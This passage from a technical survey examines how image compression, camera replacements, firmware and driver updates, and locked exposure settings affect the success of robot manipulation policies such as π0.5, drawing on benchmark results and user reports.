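Liu, Wang and Ye (2026) ran the closest test of the effect on success in *V-CAGE*, which presents a system for generating simulated demonstrations. They fine-tuned π0.5 on 100 demonstrations for each of four long tasks, once with the original images and once with HEVC-compressed ones. To set the compression, they picked about eight frames from each video, around gripper movements and fast motion, and raised the CRF to the highest level at which a model of human vision predicted that people would have trouble noticing the loss. The compression reduced file sizes by more than 93%.

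| Task | Original training images | Compressed training images |
|---|---|---|
| Weigh and scan a product, then present a payment code | 54% | 52% |
| Pack bread into a box | 54% | 50% |
| Pack stationery | 100% | 100% |
| Sort two objects into drawers | 25% | 28% |
| Average | 58.25% | 57.5% |

Each result is based on 100 rollouts. Accounting only for random variation in the rollouts, the average change of −0.75 points has a 95% interval of about −6.5 to +5, so a large loss is unlikely. A small loss could not be detected on the stationery task because both versions always succeeded. The paper does not state whether the evaluation images were compressed, so the result may instead apply to matched compression. Rendered images usually lack sensor noise, which is one of the first things a codec removes from real video.

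Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Octo, a transformer-based robot policy, on 73,499 demonstrations with real camera images, stored either losslessly or with lossy compression. They then measured its prediction error on lossless images. The error was 1.86 after training on lossless data and 1.91 after training on lossy data, an increase of about 2.6%. This comparison isolates the effect of lossy compression in training only, but it measures predicted actions on recorded frames, not success on a robot. Octo's original training also used lossily compressed images, as Chen and colleagues note, so the network may already have adapted to them.

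They also trained another policy on 335 demonstrations of picking up a toy tiger and putting it in a bowl. Lossy compression reduced the data from 5.8 GB to 77 MB, a factor of 75. The policy succeeded in all 15 trials on a real Franka arm. They conclude that compression did not reduce accuracy, but they report no policy trained on lossless data for comparison. Fifteen successes out of 15 are also compatible with a true success rate of about 80%, and an easy task can hide a moderate loss of accuracy.

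### Compressed live images

A policy trained on clean images has not been exposed to the artefacts of a codec introduced later. *StableVLA* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested already trained policies on corrupted images and included JPEG among the corruptions. At the highest severity, the success rate of π0.5 on one group of LIBERO tasks fell from 98.4% to an average of 62.4% across all the corruptions. This average does not show how much harm JPEG did, because it also covers effects such as blur, which reduced another policy's success rate to zero.

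Kim and colleagues tested compression on its own by leaving the trained policies unchanged and encoding and decoding every simulator image before the policy's own preprocessing. Their codec, SPARC, uses one neural network to turn an image into a compact grid of numbers and another to rebuild the image. A small third network compares the current frame with the previous one and drops the numbers that matter least for the task. The team trained the networks that drop numbers and rebuild the image to keep the policy's actions close to the demonstrations, not to reproduce the picture.

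They ran π0.5 on 24 kitchen tasks in RoboCasa365, a simulated benchmark, with 256 × 256 images:

| Images the policy received | Bits per pixel | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed | 24 | 41% |
| JPEG | 1.08 | 38.7% |
| SPARC | 0.080 | 61.3% |
| SPARC | 0.053 | 57.2% |
| SPARC | 0.015 | 14.4% |

The policy scored about 2.3 points lower with JPEG, a gap that could easily be chance with 50 rollouts of each task. With SPARC, however, it did much better on heavily compressed images than on the originals. Compression alone cannot add information about the scene, so the improvement probably comes from SPARC's training, which taught its decoder to produce images that lead the policy to better actions. The decoder is therefore partly an extra layer of the policy.

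Other results support this explanation. When the team kept the original encoder and decoder and trained only the selection of numbers, success stayed at 0% up to about 0.045 bits per pixel and reached 34% at 0.085. SPARC does find the parts of the image that matter, such as the gripper and the target object. Covering the regions of uncompressed images to which it gives the most bits lowered success from 41% to 2%. Kim and colleagues suggest that removing background clutter also helps the policy find its target, but covering the 30% of each uncompressed image with the fewest bits did not help by itself, and success fell from 41% to 34%.

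SPARC started from MS-ILLM, a neural image codec trained for general use. For equal success, it needed 43% fewer bits than MS-ILLM with π0.5 on RoboCasa365, 70% fewer with π0 and 24% fewer with GR00T N1.6, a VLA from NVIDIA. With π0.5, it saved 17% on VLABench and 19% on LIBERO. A version of SPARC trained with π0.5 also beat MS-ILLM when used with π0, so its gains are not specific to one policy. Standard measures of image quality were a poor guide to success, since SPARC's images scored worse than MS-ILLM's but the robot performed better with them.

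The team then tested SPARC on a real six-joint AgileX PiPER arm with three cameras. The tasks were to stack cups, put a cabbage and a carrot in a pot, and put a carrot in a drawer. The policy trained on 60 demonstrations of each task and attempted each task 10 times per test condition. SPARC succeeded more often than MS-ILLM over a wide range of bitrates and remained competitive down to 0.15 bits per pixel, though 30 attempts per condition are enough to detect only large differences. The failures included a missed grasp at 0.50 bits per pixel and a cup stacked on the wrong one at 0.13, but a policy can make such mistakes with clean images too.

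### The bitrate at which success falls

*Kinematic Hypothesis Context* (Lu, 2026) measured this limit in finer detail for robots that send video to a policy on a remote server. The experiments used OpenVLA-OFT, a faster version of OpenVLA, in simulation on LIBERO. The policy received two 256 × 256 images 2.5 times a second and, without compression, succeeded in 96.9% of rollouts.

Lu first tested a neural video codec that predicts each frame from earlier ones. From 45 down to 9.5 kbit/s (roughly 0.14 to 0.03 bits per pixel), success stayed within 7.5 percentage points of the uncompressed result. To go lower, the encoder had to skip some frames and repeat old ones. Success then dropped from 91% at 11.7 kbit/s to 39% at 6.9 kbit/s (about 0.036 to 0.021 bits per pixel). At bitrates above this drop, the choice of codec hardly matters.

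Lu's own codec exploits the fact that the robot causes much of the motion in its images. The sender and the receiver both know the joint angles, the shape of the arm and the position of the cameras, so both can predict where the arm will appear in the next frame. The sender then spends its bits on what the prediction misses. The table shows success in 1,600 rollouts per cell, for three bandwidth limits:

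| Codec | 6 kbit/s | 8.3 kbit/s | 10.7 kbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction from earlier frames only | 22.8% | 57.1% | 85.2% |
| Prediction from earlier frames and joint angles | 43.1% | 71.9% | 88.5% |
| x265, a standard HEVC encoder | 32.4% | 63.8% | 79.5% |

The x265 results overstate how well that encoder performs, because it exceeded the bitrate limits by 47% to 64%. Even at its actual rate of 15.7 kbit/s (about 0.05 bits per pixel), success was 17 points lower than without compression. Success therefore starts to drop sharply at a higher bitrate with an ordinary codec than with a specialised one.

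Stale images explain part of the drop in success. At 6 kbit/s, the codec without joint angles skipped almost half of all frames, so the policy sometimes received an image showing the arm where it had been several requests earlier. Using the joint angles only to compress the frames that were sent raised success by 7.6 points. Also using them to redraw the arm in its current position whenever a frame was skipped added another 12.8 points. At 8.3 kbit/s, losing 10% of packets cut success from 72.4% to 46.4% with joint angles and from 55.8% to 22.9% without them, on the 800 rollouts that Lu ran both with and without packet loss.

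A simpler approach is to send smaller images. At 6 kbit/s, the earlier-frames codec had a 53.1% success rate with 128 × 128 images, compared with 43.6% for Lu's original codec at full size. Retraining Lu's codec for lower bitrates raised its success rate to 72.6%. At 10.7 kbit/s, the smaller images reached only 71.0%, compared with 88.9% for Lu's codec.

The limit also depends on the policy. At about 0.024 bits per pixel, π0.5 succeeded in 55.5% of rollouts with the codec that used only earlier frames and 77.4% with the one that also used joint angles. All these rollouts were in simulation. Lu also tested the codec on recordings from real robots, where it saved 11% of the bits on the wrist camera, but did not run a real robot with it. Kim and colleagues found a similar limit on LIBERO-Plus, a version of LIBERO with altered lighting, textures and camera positions. In most of the benchmark's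 categories, both SPARC and MS-ILLM came close to the uncompressed success rate once the bitrate reached 0.03 to 0.05 bits per pixel.

JPEG at quality 95 uses about 40 times as many bits as the upper end of that range. The comparison is imperfect because JPEG needs more bits than these codecs for the same quality, and none of the results above show how a policy's success changes as JPEG quality falls. But even if JPEG needed ten times as many bits, its limit would be around 0.5 bits per pixel, well below the 1.9 used at quality 95. The small loss on RoboCasa365 at 1.08 bits per pixel fits this estimate. An ordinary high-quality JPEG setting is therefore unlikely to discard detail that a policy needs, although its artefacts could still affect a policy that is unusually sensitive to texture.

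On a slow network, the problem with JPEG is delay instead. When Kim and colleagues limited the simulated connection to 500 kbit/s, the success rate with JPEG images fell from 38.7% to 6.1%, while the rate with SPARC fell only from 57.2% to 49.0%. On their real robot's images, sending a quality 95 JPEG frame at that speed took 447 milliseconds, longer than the 333 milliseconds before the policy needed its next image, while SPARC took 140 milliseconds. Above roughly 1 Mbit/s, SPARC was slower than JPEG because its networks needed about 125 milliseconds to encode and decode each frame, while JPEG needed half a millisecond.

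Webcams rarely display their MJPEG quality setting, but a user can estimate the bits per pixel from the size of a frame. At 640 × 480, this is the number of bytes divided by 38,400, so a 73 kB frame has about 1.9 bits per pixel and a 19 kB frame has about 0.5. If frames are near the smaller size, it is worth testing a trained policy with rollouts before switching it to that format.

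## Replacement cameras, firmware and driver updates

Replacing a broken camera or installing a firmware or driver update can change several stages of the imaging pipeline at once. Neither changes the policy's code or weights, so the camera is easy to overlook when the success rate falls.

### Swapping the camera

A second unit of the same model normally has the same sensor design, colour matrix and tone curve. It differs mainly through manufacturing tolerances in the lens and the lens's alignment with the sensor. In the earlier bench example, the camera looks down from 600 millimetres and each pixel spans one millimetre. If the new unit points one degree away from the old one, the image shifts by 600 × tan 1° ≈ 10 millimetres on the bench, or 10 pixels. Reattaching the bracket slightly crooked has the same effect.

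*VersaCamVLA* (2026) tested π0.5 with four camera views in RoboTwin 2.0, a simulated benchmark. The policy's average success rate was 16 percentage points lower with perturbed camera positions than with the positions in its training data. The paper's own policy, which is designed to accept different camera arrangements, lost 0.8 points. An engineer who replaces a camera should therefore restore its position and angle before looking for differences in colour or exposure.

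Two units of the same model can also run different firmware. In *Firmware version 05.15.1.55. not available on your website*, Chen asked about a version for RealSense depth cameras that customers could not download. Support replied that it believed nine models, including the D435 and D455, would ship with that version from about February 2025. The difference should be harmless in this case, because the *D400 Series Specification Update* (RealSense, 2026), a running list of faults and changes, describes the version as functionally equivalent to the public 5.15.1.0.

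Cameras with nearly the same product name can differ much more. Many robots use Luxonis's OAK cameras. One of these, the OAK-D S2, comes with a standard colour sensor or an optional one that widens the field of view from 120 to 150 degrees. The optional sensor could tint outdoor images pink or violet until Luxonis retuned its lens shading correction, which brightens the corners of the picture.

Replacing a camera with a different model can change every stage of the imaging pipeline. The bench camera has a horizontal field of view of about 56 degrees. A replacement with a 70-degree field of view has a focal length of 457 pixels instead of 600, so objects look 24% smaller, and a block that was 160 pixels from the image centre appears 122 pixels from it. The sensor's colour filters also differ, and the colour-chart fit in *LEGS* showed that a 3 × 3 matrix can match two cameras' colours only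 approximately.

Differences between tone curves are hard to correct with exposure. Suppose the old camera uses a gamma exponent of 1/2.2 and the new one uses 1/1.8, which gives more contrast. An engineer notices that the bench looks too dark and raises the exposure by a factor of 1.37 until its brightness matches. The encoded values are:

| Surface | Old camera | New camera, same exposure | New camera, exposure raised |
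|---|---|---|---|
| Black gripper (linear 0.03) | 52 | 36 | 43 |
| Grey bench (0.18) | 117 | 98 | 117 |
| White paper (0.90) | 243 | 241 | 255 |

The bench now matches, but the gripper is still too dark and the paper's pixels are clipped. An engineer who checked only the bench would wrongly conclude that the cameras match.

Denoising, sharpening and the automatic modes also vary between makers. Two cameras that give identical pictures of a still bench can set different exposures when the gripper enters the frame, so comparing pictures of a still scene does not test the automatic modes.

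A replacement camera can also change the delay. If it delivers each frame 50 milliseconds later than the old one, a gripper moving at 0.3 metres a second appears 15 millimetres further behind its true position than it did in the demonstrations. The joint readings do not have this extra delay, so they no longer match the images in time. Timestamps help only if they refer to the same event on both cameras. Stereolabs, which makes the ZED depth cameras, has added a timestamp for the centre of the exposure. With a 30-millisecond exposure, that is 15 milliseconds later than a timestamp taken at the start.

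### Measured effects on trained models

Most tests of learned policies under camera changes, including those in *VersaCamVLA*, involve moving the camera. The clearest measurements of the effect of changing the device itself come from image recognition.

In *Characterizing and Taming Model Instability Across Edge Devices* (2020), Cidon, Pergament and colleagues mounted five phones in front of a computer screen in a curtained room. The screen displayed pictures of bottles, purses and backpacks, and each phone photographed every picture from five angles. They then ran all the photographs through one image classifier, MobileNetV2, with fixed weights. They called a picture unstable if the classifier was right on at least one phone's photograph and clearly wrong on at least one other's. In further tests, they varied one part of the processing at a time.

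| What varied | Accuracy | Unstable pictures |
|---|---|---|
| The phone (five models) | 59–64% | 14–17% |
| The software that converted RAW images (ImageMagick or Photoshop) | 54.8% and 50.0% | 14.1% |
| The file format (JPEG, PNG, WebP or HEIF) | 53.9–55.2% | 9.7% |
| The JPEG quality (100, 85 or 50) | 54.0–54.5% | 7.6% |
| The phone that ran the classifier on identical files | not given | 0.64% |

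Average accuracy barely differed between phones, but about one picture in seven changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. JPEG decoding probably caused the small effect in the last row. Two of the phones in that test decoded the same JPEG files into different pixels, and the disagreement disappeared with PNG files, which decode exactly.

The ISP figure is less certain than it looks, because the team could not access the phones' own processors and used Photoshop and ImageMagick as substitutes. The five-phone figure counts any disagreement among five devices, so it would be lower for replacing one phone with another. Some instability occurs even on the same device. In two photographs taken a second apart by one untouched phone, the classifier labelled a water bottle correctly in one and as a bubble in the other.

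Similarly, a robot policy could keep its overall success rate after a camera swap but fail at different object positions than before. Rollouts vary even without a swap, as Cowling's accidental repeat showed, so the new camera's results need to be compared with repeated runs on the old one.

Cidon and colleagues ran RAW images from the two phones that could save them through the same converter, which reduced instability by only 11.5% on average. They suspect that the phones may already have partly processed their "raw" files.

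A few images from the new device helped more. After ordinary fine-tuning on photographs from a Samsung phone, the classifier gave different predictions for Samsung and iPhone photographs in 7.2% of cases. Adding 10 iPhone photographs per class, with a training term that penalised differences between the network's internal features for the two phones, reduced this to 4.2%. Using all the iPhone photographs reduced it to 3.9%. The paper's main reported reduction of 75% appears to be measured from the original network's rate of about 15%, in which case ordinary fine-tuning accounted for more than half of it.

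*Perceiving Better Moments* (2026) found something similar with a model that enhances still frames from phone videos. The team first trained the model on one manufacturer's photographs. Fine-tuning it on 60 images from an iPhone then cut its average squared error on iPhone images by roughly two thirds. According to the paper, phone makers commonly train such models separately for each device because ISPs differ so much between devices.

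The size of the loss depends on how similar the two cameras are. In *RAW-Adapter*, a network that labels image regions was trained on RAW data from the iPhone XS Max. It scored 57.6 on that camera, 54.2 on the iPhone X, which has a very similar sensor, and 48.8 on the Samsung S9. *UniISP* (2026) trained a learned ISP only on a Sony camera's night-time RAW images and used it on a Nikon's. Object detection scored 32.1, 2.1 points below a system trained on the Nikon's own RAW images. These two results suggest that switching to a closely related sensor lowers recognition scores by a few points, but neither experiment involved a robot, whose errors can build up over a trajectory.

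Makers of driver-assistance systems face the same problem when different vehicles carry different cameras. According to *Neural Rendering for Sensor Adaptation in 3D Object Detection* (2025), a manufacturer may not be able to use one perception model across a whole fleet. The paper proposes re-rendering an existing dataset as the new cameras would have recorded it. *Understanding Cross-Rig Generalization in Automotive Perception* (2026) rendered identical simulated drives through differently arranged cameras and found that geometry alone can change performance substantially, by an amount that depends on the network's design. Both studies concern viewpoint, like *VersaCamVLA*, and neither measures the effect of a new ISP.

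### Firmware and tuning updates

Firmware contains much of a camera's image processing, so an update can alter pictures from hardware that nobody has moved. RealSense's list for its D400 cameras documents several such changes:

- Firmware 5.12.15.50, from October 2021, switched on "Color AE Priority" by default. Such controls normally let the frame rate fall in dim light, so a policy that had always received 30 frames a second could start to receive fewer.
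- In 2018, a fault reset the colour-correction parameters to their defaults for colour images from the left sensor of three models. Firmware 5.9.11 fixed it, so both the fault and the fix could change colours.
- Updating a D435i to firmware 5.11.6.200 corrupted its calibration table, which the camera needs to compute depth. The company withdrew that version.
- After some updates, the D435 can measure depth at fewer pixels outdoors in the shade with auto-exposure on than it did under older firmware. RealSense does not plan to fix this.

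Labs cannot always go back to an old firmware version. New D455 cameras do not accept firmware 5.12.15.50 or earlier. A lab that recorded its demonstrations on an older D455 running one of those versions cannot install the same version on a new replacement, and has to turn off the frame-rate feature manually if it was off during recording.

Li's *gain performance get worse on color image after firmware update to 5.12.12*, a single user's report about a D415 in a 3D scanner, describes a change that does not appear in that list. After an update from firmware 5.9.2 to 5.12.12, the colour images had more noise and lost smooth gradations, even with the gain control at 1. Li also found that the gain control had behaved differently in the old version, so the same gain value could produce a different image after the update. The thread contains no diagnosis. Support recommended matching versions of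 the camera library, but this did not satisfy Li, who reported that firmware 5.10.6 or earlier gave better pictures.

Processing settings can also be stored outside the firmware. Luxonis distributes tuning files that a program loads into the camera, and its *Image Quality* page offers one that changes the colours and lens shading of a wide-angle sensor in direct sunlight. Luxonis says version 3.0.0 of its software library fixed pink images on one group of cameras. On Linux, d3vv3 proposed a libcamera patch that supplies a black level, a colour matrix and auto-exposure settings for a sensor that previously had no tuning file. If the project adopted it, an ordinary software update would change the image colours on every laptop or robot with that sensor.

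These changes all improve the picture for a person looking at it, but a policy that learned from pink or uncorrected images would receive unfamiliar ones after the fix. Some announced changes affect only users who choose a new setting, such as the maximum auto-exposure time that Luxonis later added to some cameras. A recent Luxonis update, however, changes behaviour without a new setting, because networks that take images straight from the camera now follow the crop, stretch or padding mode in the model's file.

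Release notes are often too brief for an engineer to predict how an update will affect images. A summary of one ZED release from Stereolabs lists fixes "across white balance and video settings", which could mean a corrected menu or different colours in every frame.

None of these release notes and user reports describes a learned policy failing after a firmware update, and no published experiment appears to have run the same policy on two firmware versions. The documents show that updates change images, but they can't be used to estimate how much a policy's success rate would drop.

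### Drivers, libraries and backends

Most robot programs read webcams through OpenCV, which communicates with the camera through separate software called a backend. On Linux, the backends include V4L2, the kernel's video interface, and FFmpeg, a multimedia library. If a program does not specify a backend, the default can depend on how OpenCV was built or installed.

The backend and the library version affect which format the camera delivers. According to a reply in the forum thread *cv.VideoCapture() API backend issue*, OpenCV sets up the camera itself and ignores settings made by other tools. It defaults to 640 × 480, or the nearest available size, and an uncompressed format, so a program that needs MJPEG has to request it. Requesting MJPEG worked for the user who had asked.

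*Lerobot Camera Backend Issues* is also a single LeRobot user's report. The user recorded a dataset with an SO-101 arm and two cameras, trained an ACT policy overnight and could not run it the next morning. LeRobot first warned that it had failed to select MJPEG and was "continuing with default format". It then stopped with an error because it could not set the frame width to 640 pixels, although the camera already reported a width of 640.

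Both cameras worked in other programs. Restarting the computer, reinstalling the Python environment and trying a second machine did not help. The user then edited LeRobot to force the V4L2 backend instead of the automatic choice, and recording worked again. The user suspects an automatic system update caused the problem but did not confirm this. The package list contains two OpenCV packages, versions 4.12 and 4.13, that supply the same Python module. Nobody in the thread examined whether that contributed.

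LeRobot stopped with an error when it failed to set the width, but it only gave a warning when it failed to set the pixel format. Without the width error, the policy could have run on YUYV frames after training on MJPEG ones. The camera in this report offers both formats at 640 × 480 and 30 frames a second, so a check of frame size and frame rate would not have revealed the mismatch.

In *How to use the lerobot_eval command*, another user with the same kind of arm reports similar symptoms. The camera resolution changed from 640 × 480 to 1,280 × 800, which also changed the picture's proportions, and new settings had no effect. The replies only guess at the cause, but they summarise a LeRobot bug report in which the requested settings failed when FFmpeg was automatically chosen as the backend, while V4L2 accepted the same settings. In *Is it possible to get USB camera working with SO101 arm*,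 a user running Linux inside Windows found the same bug report, but switching to V4L2 did not solve the problem. Together, these reports make backend choice a plausible cause of lost settings, but none of them measures its effect on a policy.

A failure that appears after a library upgrade may have another cause. *Difference of VideoCapture in OpenCV 4.4.0 and OpenCV 3.4.0* reports that camera settings that worked in the older version produced no frames in the newer one. However, the old program requested MJPEG before the frame rate and size, while the new one requested it last. This change in order may explain the failure, since the OpenCV forum reply recommends requesting MJPEG first when setting the size fails. Running the old program unchanged with the new library would have shown whether the upgrade alone caused the failure.

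Firmware and library versions also have to match. Firmware 5.16.0.1 for RealSense cameras sends motion-sensor readings in a new 32-bit format, and RealSense warns that older versions of its library corrupt them. Operating system updates can affect timing too. RealSense lists two Windows 11 builds with a 50% chance of losing up to 80% of frames, and the remedy is to return to an earlier build.

### Controls that reset or do not apply

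Many USB cameras don't keep a user's settings. *USB Camera Settings*, a University of Melbourne robotics course guide, warns that settings may return to their defaults when someone plugs in the camera or restarts the computer, and may not persist when a program opens the camera. A loose cable can therefore reset them. Cowling also warns that reconnecting a camera may restore its defaults.

A camera's current settings can also differ from its defaults for no obvious reason. In the guide's list of controls for a Logitech C922 webcam, the low-light frame-rate setting is on although its default is off. The same was true of Cowling's two cameras, and Cowling concluded that something had changed the setting before the experiment. An untouched camera may therefore not run at the frame rate its published defaults imply.

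Reconnecting a camera can change its USB speed as well as its control settings. D400 cameras sometimes register as USB 2 devices when plugged into a USB 3 port, more often if the plug goes in slowly. RealSense lists this as a fault it will not fix. USB 2 supports fewer combinations of resolution, frame rate and format, so a program that accepts any available combination may continue with a different one.

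Software sometimes accepts a setting without applying it. *ZedX not auto adjusting* (benijohn) describes a vehicle whose ZED X cameras streamed video to a second computer, which read it through ROS 1, an older version of the ROS robot software. The configuration file switched auto-exposure on, and the software reported it as on. But when the vehicle drove from indoors to outdoors, the image became very bright or very dark and stayed that way. Updating the camera library did not help.

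Auto-exposure did work on the same streams in the manufacturer's viewer, and later in ROS 2, so the fault was probably in the ROS 1 software, which Stereolabs no longer maintains. The comparison is imperfect because the user had reinstalled the onboard computer between the tests, and this is again a single user's report. The thread is also relevant to logging, because the viewer displayed an exposure and gain of zero over the stream but 92 and 34 when connected directly to the camera.

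RealSense's list includes two faults of this kind that the company had not fixed by March 2026. If a user raises the laser power from 150 to 360 while the camera is streaming depth and infrared images, the real power stays at 150, which the user can detect by reading the value back. The laser projects an infrared pattern for measuring depth, but on the D415 and D435 the pattern also appears as speckles in the colour image when the laser is near full power. The second fault affects another group of cameras, which produce completely black colour frames at 60 frames a second when manual exposure is set to 156 or less. They work normally at 30 frames a second.

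### Detecting a change

The most direct way to test whether the images have changed is to capture a fixed reference scene. Before recording demonstrations, the operator parks the arm in a set position, places a colour chart at a marked spot under the usual lamps and saves the frames the policy would receive. After any swap, update or reconnection, the operator repeats the capture and compares the average pixel values of each chart patch with those in the saved frames.

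Noise in individual pixels hardly matters here. If each pixel fluctuates by 5 levels, the average over a patch of 50 × 50 pixels fluctuates by about 5 / √2,500 = 0.1 level. Flicker and changes in the lamps matter more, so the operator should average a few seconds of video and repeat the capture several times on the unchanged system to measure how much the results normally vary.

A chart test has three main gaps. First, it can't tell whether the camera changed or the lamps did. The simplest way to find out is to keep the old camera and photograph the same chart with it on the same day. Second, flat patches contain no fine texture, so new denoising or sharpening barely alters their averages. Adding a printed ruler or a piece of patterned cloth shows that difference, and the ruler also shows a shift or a change of scale. Third, a still scene can't show slower auto-exposure or a longer delay.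 To measure delay, the operator can command a sudden joint movement and count the frames until the picture changes. To test auto-exposure, the operator can bring the gripper into view and compare the bench's brightness over the next second with the original recording.

Control values and versions take little effort to log. A useful log includes the firmware, driver, operating system, OpenCV and camera-library versions, the backend, the resolution and pixel format actually delivered, and every control as read back from the camera. Some programs already check some camera settings. DeepLabCut, which tracks animal posture, compares the requested resolution and frame rate with what the camera provides, and according to its *OpenCV backend* page, the user can choose whether a mismatch causes a warning or an error.

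Accurately logged settings can still be misleading. The Melbourne guide's list for the C922 includes an exposure value of 250 and a white balance of 4000 K, but it marks both as inactive because the automatic modes are on, so they do not describe the current image. The ZED report shows that software can report auto-exposure as on when it has no effect, and Li's report suggests that the same gain value can mean different things under two firmware versions. Recorded firmware versions can also conflict. In *D455 Auto-Exposure Gradually Overexposes (White-Out) After Startup on ROS1 Noetic*, the user lists firmware 5.13.0.55, while the attached settings file lists 5.14.0.0. Reading the version from the camera at the start of each session avoids that ambiguity.

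Comparing live images with the training recordings needs no chart and works on every rollout. For each training episode, a script can compute the average luma, the saturation and the red/green and blue/green ratios. If one of these measures has a mean of *m* and a standard deviation of *s* across the training episodes, a new rollout with the value *v* is

*z* = (*v* − *m*) / *s*

standard deviations from normal, and a value beyond about 3 in either direction deserves a look. The threshold depends on the recordings. Fifty demonstrations from one afternoon may vary so little that a harmless change in daylight triggers the alarm, while demonstrations from many rooms may vary so much that a real fault does not.

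Cowling's measurements show that images can match the training recordings in brightness but differ in contrast and sharpness. On the wrist camera in normal light, average luma was 161.6, within about 1% of the 163.3 in the training recordings, but contrast was 15% lower and sharpness, corrected for brightness, was 28% lower. The scene may have caused this, since a bright reflection on the floor appeared in those images and not in the training ones. Image statistics can show a difference, but someone has to look at the frames to find out whether the camera, the light or an object caused it. Some differences don't hurt the policy. The front images that day were warmer and more saturated, with no measurable effect on success.

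Cowling suggests using the brightness of the first frame rather than the average over the whole rollout, which also depends on what happened during the rollout. The first frames of each rollout make a rough reference scene if the arm is parked, the object is in a standard place and auto-exposure has settled.

| Check | Changes it can find | Changes it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Colour chart in a fixed scene | Colour matrix, white balance, tone curve, exposure | Texture, delay, the behaviour of automatic modes during movement |
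| Logged controls and versions | Resets, updates, a different backend or format | Settings that do not take effect, new processing behind an unchanged control |
| Image statistics against training data | Large shifts in brightness or colour, whatever the cause | Small geometric shifts, errors that cancel in the average, delay |

Frame timing needs its own check because LeRobot's recorded timestamps follow the planned frame rate even if the camera falls behind. Cowling's count of repeated frames can reveal a camera that delivers too few frames, but only the joint-movement test would reveal one that delivers every frame late.

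## Locked camera settings and the alternatives

Locked settings are camera controls held at fixed values, with the automatic modes switched off. A locked camera doesn't adjust when a gripper, a dark jacket or a red cloth enters the frame, but it also doesn't compensate when the room gets darker. Whether to lock the settings depends largely on whether the objects in the frame or the room lighting varies more where the robot works.

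### What locking holds constant

Let *L* be the linear brightness of a surface under the light in the room, and let *g* be the camera's total exposure, which combines exposure time and gain. With a pure power-law tone curve, the surface's encoded value is

*v* = 255 (*gL*)^(1/2.2).

Locking makes *g* a constant, so the same light always gives the same pixel value. An auto-exposure loop with plain-average metering instead settles at *g* = *Y* / *M*, where *Y* is its target and *M* is the average brightness of the frame. Then

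*v* = 255 (*YL* / *M*)^(1/2.2),

and the pixel value depends on how bright the surface is relative to everything else in view. If the lamps double in brightness, *L* and *M* double together and *v* stays the same. If a black gripper arrives, only *M* changes, and every other pixel brightens.

The table applies both formulas to the grey bench from the gripper example. Its last two rows use changes in light that Cowling measured: the spread of workspace readings over one morning with the lamps on, and the drop at the front camera in the darkened room. The automatic column assumes that the loop has settled and has not reached its limits.

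| Change | Bench with auto-exposure | Bench with locked exposure |
|---|---|---|
| None | 123 | 123 |
| Black gripper covers 30% of the frame | 140 | 123 |
| White gripper covers 30% of the frame | 92 | 123 |
| Light rises from 477 to 556 lux | 123 | 132 |
| Light falls by a factor of 10.7 | 123 | 42 |

Locking the camera settings makes more sense in a room with blinds and steady lamps, where the gripper disturbs the image more than the light does. Beside a window, changing daylight can easily disturb the image more than the gripper does.

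Locking the exposure time also keeps motion blur constant and prevents the camera from lowering its frame rate in dim light. With several cameras, it stops each one from adjusting independently, so the relative brightness of the front and wrist images stays the same throughout a rollout.

These benefits require locking the camera before the first demonstration. Suppose a team records in automatic mode, and the bench has a pixel value of 140 whenever the black gripper fills 30% of the view. If the team then locks the camera for the rollouts, the bench stays at 123 when the gripper fills 30% of the view. The policy receives a combination of gripper position and brightness that never appeared in the demonstrations, so locking late causes a distribution shift.

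Locking makes experiments easier to repeat, because policies tested on different days receive the same images if the scene and light are the same. It can also complicate a comparison if only one side uses it. In *LEGS*, the policies trained on the team's synthetic images ran with fixed exposure and white balance, while those trained on human demonstrations or simpler synthetic images ran in automatic mode, so the camera could have caused part of the difference in success. To check this, the team ran its own policies again in automatic mode. They succeeded in 18 of 60 trials, still well ahead of the 6 of 60 for the policies trained on simpler synthetic images.

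### How to lock a camera

The procedure takes a few minutes:

1. Light the bench as it will be during the demonstrations, open the camera and let the automatic modes settle. The wait also lets the camera warm up, since heat can shift the lens's focus slightly.
2. Move the arm through the task and note the exposure times and gains that the automatic mode chooses. Pick an exposure time that is short enough to limit motion blur and, under lamps that flicker, fits the mains frequency. Make up the missing brightness with gain or, better, with more light.
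3. Switch off automatic exposure, gain, white balance and focus, and then set the chosen values. Turn off backlight compensation (which brightens a subject in front of a bright background) and the low-light frame-rate feature, and set the flicker filter to a fixed value.
4. Read every control back from the camera and compare it with the intended value.
5. Save the values with the dataset, and have the robot's program apply them each time it starts, since reconnecting a camera can reset them. The program should then discard frames until the picture is steady.

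In the second step, the exposure needs to be lower than the brightest setting that doesn't clip, because a locked camera cannot reduce it when the sun comes out. If white paper sits at 0.9 of the sensor's range, doubling the light clips it. Halving the exposure puts the paper at 0.45, so it doesn't clip when the light doubles. The image is darker and noisier, with mid-grey at an encoded value of 85 instead of 117, but this does little harm if the demonstrations are equally dark.

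A program can easily lock only some of a camera's settings, such as exposure time, gain and focus, and leave white balance and the flicker filter on automatic. It may also start using video after one second, before the image processor has settled. Measured sharpness then drifts from one capture to the next, even though the pictures look the same to a person. Waiting for about 100 frames, or five seconds at 20 frames a second, gives a wider margin.

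Two physical checks reveal most incomplete locks. The first is to slide a large white card into the frame, then a red one, and measure a patch of bench that neither card covers or shades. The patch's red, green and blue values should stay within the normal noise. The second is to switch on an extra lamp, which should make the same patch brighter for as long as the lamp is on. If the patch returns to its old value within a second, auto-exposure is still running, even if the software reports that it is off.

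### What locking costs in a dim room

In Cowling's experiment, the light at the front camera fell by a factor of 10.7 when the lamps went off, but average luma hardly moved because the cameras adjusted. With locked exposure and a gamma of 2.2, the average would have fallen from about 161 to

161 / 10.7^(1/2.2) ≈ 55,

ignoring noise. The wrist camera would have ended up at about 56. A sheet of white paper encoded as 243 in normal light would have come out at 83, so the whole scene would have occupied the bottom third of the 0 to 255 scale.

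Software could multiply the encoded values by 2.9 to restore the average. Neighbouring levels would then be about three apart, and photon noise would be about 3.3 times as large relative to the signal as in normal light. Lengthening the exposure avoids much of this by collecting more light, while raising the gain avoids only the coarse levels and some of the readout noise.

Cowling did not test locked exposure, so its effect on the four policies is unknown. The nearest estimate comes from RawVLA-Bench, a simulated benchmark by Liu and colleagues that varies the brightness of the simulator's lamps and then forms a RAW image with sensor noise. Its low-light condition is 2.5 to 4 stops darker than normal, a range that includes Cowling's 3.4-stop drop. The benchmark's default image processing never adjusts exposure, so it behaves like a locked camera. With this processing, π0.5's success rate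 on the LIBERO tasks fell from 96.75% in normal light to 59.55% in low light, over 2,000 rollouts in each condition. A real camera has different noise, and a small network trained from scratch may do worse than π0.5, but a loss of this size would exceed any benefit of locking measured so far.

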